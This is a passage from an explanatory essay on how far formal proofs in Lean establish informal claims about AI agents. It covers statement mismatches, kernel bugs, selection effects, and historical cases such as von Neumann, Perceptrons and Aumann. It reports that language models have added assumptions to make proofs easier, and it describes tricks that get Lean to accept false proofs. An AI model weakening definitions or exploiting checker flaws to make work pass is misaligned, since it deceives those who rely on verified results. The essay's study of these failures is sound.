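The constant latent has slightly too much mediation error to qualify. Every other deterministic latent has a redundancy error of at least 0.469 bits, which we can show by arranging the four possible pairs of bits in a ring, 00, 01, 11, 10, so that neighbors have one bit in common. If the latent takes different values on two neighbors, someone who sees only the common bit can't be sure of the latent's value, and this adds $0.469/2$ bits to the redundancy error. A latent that is not constant must change at least twice around the ring, so the total is at least 0.469 bits.

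The best deterministic latent that qualifies therefore has ten times the redundancy error of $\Lambda$. If $\Lambda$ reveals $X$ only 1% of the time, the ratio is 100, so no constant works. The original theorem is unaffected, since copying $X$ gives a lower sum than $\Lambda$. The stronger version fails because a stochastic latent can randomize between being constant and copying $X$, while a deterministic latent has to do one or the other. It fails only narrowly, since the constant latent would qualify if we allowed another 0.054 bits of mediation error.

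### Proving the wrong statement

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Such checking would have exposed the bad approximation in the 2025 proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45% of them with some Lean code. By mid-November, three of the papers had been retracted because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

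According to Lean's reference manual, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, "but not whether it is the intended statement". The work on natural latents soon produced two examples of this problem. In one, the contributor who lowered the constant to 698 had proved that figure for an intermediate quantity, while the main theorem in the files still had 1771.

The other mismatch was in an extension of the theorem to any number of observations. Its author had read and accepted the formal definitions, then noticed that they required only that we can recover the latent from all the observations *but one*. The intended condition was that we can recover it from *any single* observation. The difference is easy to miss because the two conditions are the same when there are only two observations. Lean had correctly verified a weaker theorem than the intended one, which the author later proved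 as well.

Changing a definition can also make a proof easier. For *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny built seven small Lean files that demonstrate this and other tricks. Three of them alter definitions or types so that Lean and a separate checker both accept what looks like a proof that 2 + 2 = 5 or that 1 is prime. Only someone who reads the definitions will notice. Honest authors sometimes simplify as well. Reservoir's *formal-mathfin*, a Lean library of financial mathematics, marks 19 of its 804 results as proving less than the theorems they are named after. Language models have also added assumptions to make a proof easier, according to one researcher who followed the natural latents work.

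Lean can verify what follows from a definition of an agent or a failure, but not whether the definition matches the informal claim. Readers therefore have to judge the four choices described in the first section themselves.

### Faults in the checker

Lean relies on a small program called the *kernel* to check every proof, and the kernel can have bugs. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which says that repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing odd numbers $n$ with $3n+1$ leads to 1 from any positive whole number. The disproof was false, but Lean accepted it. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the kernel failed to check certain arguments in a definition, which made it possible to prove anything. The Lean team had a fix ready an hour after receiving a report on July 28.

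Nanoda, an independent checker, had also accepted the disproof, because of an unrelated bug. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) knows of no case in which an independent checker has caught an error that the kernel missed, and compares using one to towing a spare car that also breaks down. De Moura, who created Lean, points out that the disproof needed two different bugs to get past both programs. Nanoda's developers had fixed theirs a week before the Lean bug was reported, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the disproof. This supports using a second checker, as long as people keep it up to date.

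Lean's release notes of August 10 (Lean, 2026) list several further ways to make the kernel accept a false proof, and those of September 14 (Lean, 2026) list three more, which AI-assisted testing had uncovered. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a different kind of fault, outside the kernel. A function that cuts pieces out of text gave one result in Lean's logic and another in compiled code, and this contradiction was enough to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The proof relied on the compiler, and this appeared as an extra entry in Lean's list of the axioms used.

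In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) attributes the sudden run of bugs to AI models that had become very good at finding them. Breitner had not yet seen a model exploit one unasked. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a kernel that Lean added in October 2026. Claude wrote it under Breitner's supervision and proved it consistent, assuming that the set theory used in the proof is consistent. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the kernel, but not in the compiler that builds it.

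### Checking the natural latents proof

The best protection against an error in the formal statement was an independent formalization of the same conjecture, which another researcher had written without AI before Lorell's announcement. With a little connecting code, Lorell's proof also proves that version. The researcher then ran the result through *comparator*, a tool that takes a trusted statement and checks that a submitted proof establishes exactly that statement, using only permitted axioms. Readers can therefore accept the result without trusting a definition written by a language model.

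A separate check of the proof for 698 found that it used only Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out the compiler trick. One reader also used several AI models to search for exploits, and the search found none. The search is weaker evidence than the axiom check, because models reviewing AI-written text may repeat its mistakes.

The bug behind the Collatz disproof could get past Comparator, as could another that Lean's developers fixed in the August 10 release, the day before Lorell's announcement. These bugs would have affected the proof only if someone had exploited them, and anyone can rerun the check with a newer version and a second kernel. Two people who formalize a conjecture separately are unlikely to make the same slip, but they could share a mistaken idea of what a natural latent should be.

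## How to infer reliability from a record of selected cases

We can't infer from the preceding sections how often informal claims about agents turn out to be true, even if every proof in them is correct, because the claims researchers have settled are not a random sample of those people have made.

### Which claims get settled

Researchers tend to formalize a claim when they see a way to do it, when many people rely on it, or when they suspect it is wrong. Many of the claims in this record are that an agent *must* fail. A single counterexample refutes such a claim, so false ones are often quicker to settle than true ones. People also look for counterexamples to claims they distrust, which helps false claims get settled sooner.

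Easy confirmations may also go unpublished. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Robert Aumann (1976) presented a now-famous theorem "with some diffidence" because it was "mathematically trivial" in the right framework. Others may have withheld similar results. Other pressures favor confirmations. The claim that AIXI is uncomputable was true, and it was easy to settle partly because it was already close to mathematics.

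The people who formalize a claim choose the definitions, and they often know which result they want. If a claim allows three reasonable definitions of "agent" and three of "failure", and is true under three of the nine combinations, a supporter and a critic can each publish a correct theorem. For example, Nayebi's impossibility result assumes that the reward for switching off is 0, while Hudson's positive result assumes that the agent can refuse shutdown without penalty. Neither assumption is an error, but each makes the result easier to prove.

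Scoring the cases also takes judgment. The two rules in the first section make it harder for a lenient scorer to call a vague claim "qualified" instead of "refuted", but the scorer still has to decide what the original wording covered.

### A worked estimate

All the figures here are invented. Suppose researchers have settled ten claims, and two survived as stated. Let $\theta$ be the chance that a claim of this type survives. With a uniform prior, which treats every value of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely beforehand, the expected value of $\theta$ after $s$ survivals in $n$ cases is

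$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}.$$

For two survivals in ten, this is 3/12, or 25%. If three of the other eight claims were "qualified" and a more generous scorer counts them as survivals, the estimate rises to 6/12, or 50%, without any new proof.

| How we treat the ten cases | Survivals | Estimate | 95% range for $\theta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Qualified" counts as not surviving | 2 of 10 | 25% | 6% to 52% |
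| Three "qualified" claims count as surviving | 5 of 10 | 50% | 23% to 77% |
| As in the first row, but the cases form five pairs that stand or fall together | 1 of 5 | 29% | 4% to 64% |

The last row matters because several claims in a record may depend on the same model or the same assumption. Two results about AIXI, for example, are less informative than two results about unrelated agents.

None of these ranges allows for selection. Suppose people have made 100 claims, half of them true as stated, and researchers settle 4% of the true ones and 16% of the false ones. The record will contain two true claims and eight false ones, just as before, but the real rate is 50%. In general, if the record contains $t$ true and $f$ false claims, and researchers settle true claims at rate $r_T$ and false ones at rate $r_F$, the odds that a claim is true are about

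$$\frac{t}{f}\times\frac{r_F}{r_T}.$$

Here the odds are $\frac{2}{8}\times\frac{16}{4}=1$, a probability of 50%. If true claims were twice as likely as false ones to be settled, the odds would be 1:8, a probability of about 11%. A longer record would not help. With 200 survivals in 1,000 cases, the 95% range would shrink to about 18% to 23%, but the correct probability under the first pair of settlement rates would still be 50%.

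Ninety of the 100 claims remain unsettled, so without any assumption about selection, the share that is true could be anywhere between 2% and 92%. A fairer estimate would start from a list that was not chosen for its outcomes, such as every general claim in an old research agenda. Someone who did not know the results would decide what each claim covered, and the count would include the claims that remain open.

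### Von Neumann's proof and the choice it left open

Other fields have longer records, but people remember their famous cases partly because something went wrong, so we can't estimate a success rate from them. They do show how what a theorem proves can differ from what people think it proves.

In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published a proof that seemed to rule out *hidden variables*, unobserved facts that would fix the outcome of every quantum measurement in advance. The proof assumed that the average of a sum of two quantities is always the sum of their averages. This holds in quantum mechanics, even for quantities that no experiment can measure together. But if hidden variables fix every outcome, each average is just a single value, so the values themselves must add in the same way. In suitable units, measuring an electron's spin along either of two perpendicular directions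 gives 1 or −1, while measuring the quantity that represents their sum gives $\sqrt2$ or $-\sqrt2$. Two numbers that are each 1 or −1 can't add up to either result, so the assumption immediately excludes hidden variables.

Grete Hermann, a mathematician and philosopher, objected in 1935 that von Neumann had no reason to extend the rule from quantum averages to states with hidden variables, but few physicists noticed. In 1952 David Bohm published a hidden-variable theory that reproduces the predictions of quantum mechanics, and in 1966 John Bell published much the same objection as Hermann's. The philosophers Jeffrey Bub and Dennis Dieks have since defended von Neumann, arguing that he meant the proof to exclude only hidden variables that preserve the way quantum mechanics represents physical quantities. If they are right, later readers overstated what von Neumann had proved.

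In 2021 the philosopher Radin Dardashti argued that an impossibility theorem in physics shows only that certain assumptions cannot all hold together. These include easily overlooked assumptions about which mathematical structures represent the physical world. We can choose which assumption to reject. Bohm's theory, for example, keeps hidden variables and gives up von Neumann's rule about sums. Thornley treated a theorem about shutdown similarly, giving up complete preferences to keep an agent neutral about when it shuts down.

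The surer we are of the other assumptions, the more such a theorem should lower our confidence in its target. In another invented example, if we give hidden variables a probability of 50% and each of four other assumptions a probability of 90%, all independently, then learning that the five can't all be true lowers the probability of hidden variables to about 26%. If we were 99% sure of each of the other four, it would fall to about 4%. Recording the theorem simply as "hidden variables are impossible" treats the other assumptions as certain.

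### What the perceptron theorems covered

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* (1969) studied simple neural networks that output "yes" if a weighted sum of the outputs of many feature detectors exceeds a threshold. Each detector takes some set of an image's pixels as input. The book proves that no such network can correctly determine whether the number of black pixels is odd for every image unless at least one detector takes all the pixels as input.

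The case of two pixels is easy to check. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be 1 for black and 0 for white, and let each detector see only one pixel. The network answers "yes" when $w_1x_1+w_2x_2>\theta$, where $\theta$ is now the threshold. To be right about all four images, it needs

$$0\le\theta,\qquad w_1>\theta,\qquad w_2>\theta,\qquad w_1+w_2\le\theta.$$

The middle two conditions give $w_1+w_2>2\theta$, which is at least $\theta$ because $\theta$ is not negative. This contradicts the last condition.

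An additional layer solves this. A threshold unit can compute from $x_1$ and $x_2$ a value $h$ that is 1 when both pixels are black and 0 otherwise. Then $x_1+x_2-2h$ is 1 when exactly one pixel is black and 0 otherwise.

Many readers nevertheless thought the book's negative results applied to neural networks in general. Minsky and Papert had encouraged this by stating their intuition that extending the work to more layers would be "sterile", although they presented this as a question for research, not a theorem. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that networks with additional layers could learn tasks of this type through backpropagation, which adjusts all the layers to reduce the error. The theorems about perceptrons remained true, but Minsky and Papert had never proved the broader claim.

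### The gap in Aumann's theorem

By Aumann's theorem, two people with the same prior cannot "agree to disagree". If their current probabilities for an event are *common knowledge*, those probabilities must be equal. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

In the formal model, each person's information divides the possible states of the world into cells, and the person learns only which cell contains the true state. Let $P$ be the smallest set that contains the true state and is made up of whole cells for both people. A fact is common knowledge if it holds throughout $P$. Suppose it is common knowledge that the first person's probability for event $A$ is $q_1$ and the second person's is $q_2$. In each of the first person's cells $C_j$ inside $P$, we have $p(A\cap C_j)=q_1\,p(C_j)$, where $p$ is the shared prior. Adding these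 up gives

$$p(A\cap P)=q_1\,p(P).$$

The same argument gives $p(A\cap P)=q_2\,p(P)$, so $q_1=q_2$.

Two people can know each other's probabilities for an event and still disagree. Aumann gives an example with four equally likely states, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. One person learns only whether the state is in $\{a,b\}$ or $\{c,d\}$, and the other learns only whether it is $d$. The event is "$a$ or $d$", and the true state is $a$. The first person's probability is 1/2 and the second's is 1/3, and each knows the other's number. But the second person can't rule out $c$, and in state $c$ the first would not know whether the second's probability was 1/3 or 1.

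Lichtenberg reported in *Economists have been teaching an unproven proof for 50 years* (June 1, 2026) that a system built by the company Axiom Math had flagged an assumption that Aumann stated but never proved. The economist Scott Kominers, who worked on the project, said that "the proof was implicitly relying on more than people realized". *Lean Pool* (2026), a paper about an archive of formalized mathematics, credits the original report, *We Can't Agree to Disagree, Formally*, to Ruize Chen, Ben Eltschig, Kominers, Ken Ono and Jujian Zhang. The Lean files in Axiom Math's *Agree to Disagree* include the system's output and a version of the proof cleaned up by hand.

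The headline's "unproven" is too strong. Aumann proves the theorem from his formal definitions and acknowledges an "implicit assumption" that the way each person's information divides the states is itself common knowledge. He argues that this assumption does not make the theorem less general, because a full description of a state includes what each person learns in it. He also argues, in one paragraph, that the formal definition of common knowledge matches the informal one, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Common Knowledge* presents this as a separate proof.

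Philosophers had examined the assumptions before Axiom Math did. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (Lederman 2015) discusses four that the proof uses but that Aumann's one-sentence statement of the theorem does not make explicit. Two of them are that the people have common knowledge of which prior they share and common knowledge that each of them updates it by conditioning on new information.

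In *50 Years of Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked what the formalization had taught anyone that was not already well known. A reader answered that people had learned from it that a common prior is a stronger assumption than necessary. We can see this in the proof above, whose conclusion requires only that $q_1 = q_2$, where $q_1$ is the probability of $A$ given $P$ under the first person's prior and $q_2$ is the same probability under the second person's. The two priors may differ about everything else.

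One scorer could score this case as confirmed, because the proof is valid and Lean accepts a version of it. Another could score it as qualified, because of the assumptions Lederman lists. Someone who had read only the headline might score it as an error that lasted 50 years. In a record of ten cases, changing one score moves the estimate by 1/12, or about eight percentage points.

### Does the mathematics earn the confidence?

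People who work on agent foundations disagree with their critics about whether formalizing these claims makes them more trustworthy. In *Agent foundations*, Altair argues that the main task is to find the right concepts, and that theorems about them can then help us build safer systems. Altair thinks people already have enough information about agents but don't understand it well enough, so experiments would add little at this stage. Altair's model is computer science, where researchers worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before anyone built a quantum computer.

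An anonymous critic in the discussion replied that mathematics gives an impression of certainty that is unwarranted until someone shows that the model fits the world. The critic also saw a selection effect in Altair's example, since we hear about the abstract mathematics that later proved useful but not about the far larger amount that never did. Computation may have been unusually easy to formalize, in which case it is a poor guide to agency.

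Another commenter answered that most experiments are forgotten too, and that a base rate ignores how valuable the successes are. The commenter argued that Einstein's thought experiments and Turing's machines account for a large share of scientific progress, however many similar efforts failed. The critic responded that experiments eliminate bad theories, as they are meant to, whereas someone who never tests a theory can keep proving theorems about the wrong thing. Altair objected that researchers can stay in contact with reality without doing experiments, and described constantly worrying about whether assumptions match it.

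Both sides are partly arguing about which earlier cases agent foundations resembles, and even the computing example is uncertain. Altair described Turing as trying to understand computation in order to build better computers, but was not confident of that description. Commenters pointed out that Turing's 1936 work addressed a problem in pure mathematics and that the practical machines came later. Another commenter suggested that agents might turn out to be more like complex systems, where some theorems hold but much of the behavior has to be observed or simulated.

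The AI researcher Richard Ngo once raised a similar doubt. Someone had compared the search for a theory of rationality to early astronomy, where people who believed in simple circular orbits were wrong but closer to the eventual answer than those who expected no simple rule. Ngo replied that planetary motion is relatively easy to formalize, whereas people studying what makes startups succeed, or what makes people happy, could spend a long time refining elegant equations that rest on unjustified simplifications. Ngo has since changed position "dramatically" and now largely endorses the view those doubts were aimed at, but the comparison with startups still needs an answer.

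Successful predictions would be better evidence than any of these analogies. When a commenter asked for predictions about current systems, Wyeth reported having predicted that language models, without further training, would be reasonably good at predicting sequences drawn from the type of universal mixture that AIXI uses. An experiment apparently confirmed this, though Wyeth called the connection very loose and wanted a follow-up. After more than three years, Altair's own work had not yet produced a theory definite enough to test.

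The argument about valuable successes supports doing this research more than believing any particular result. If one formal theory in 50 proved correct and was important enough, funding all 50 could be worthwhile, even though a theory picked at random would have only a 2% chance of being correct.
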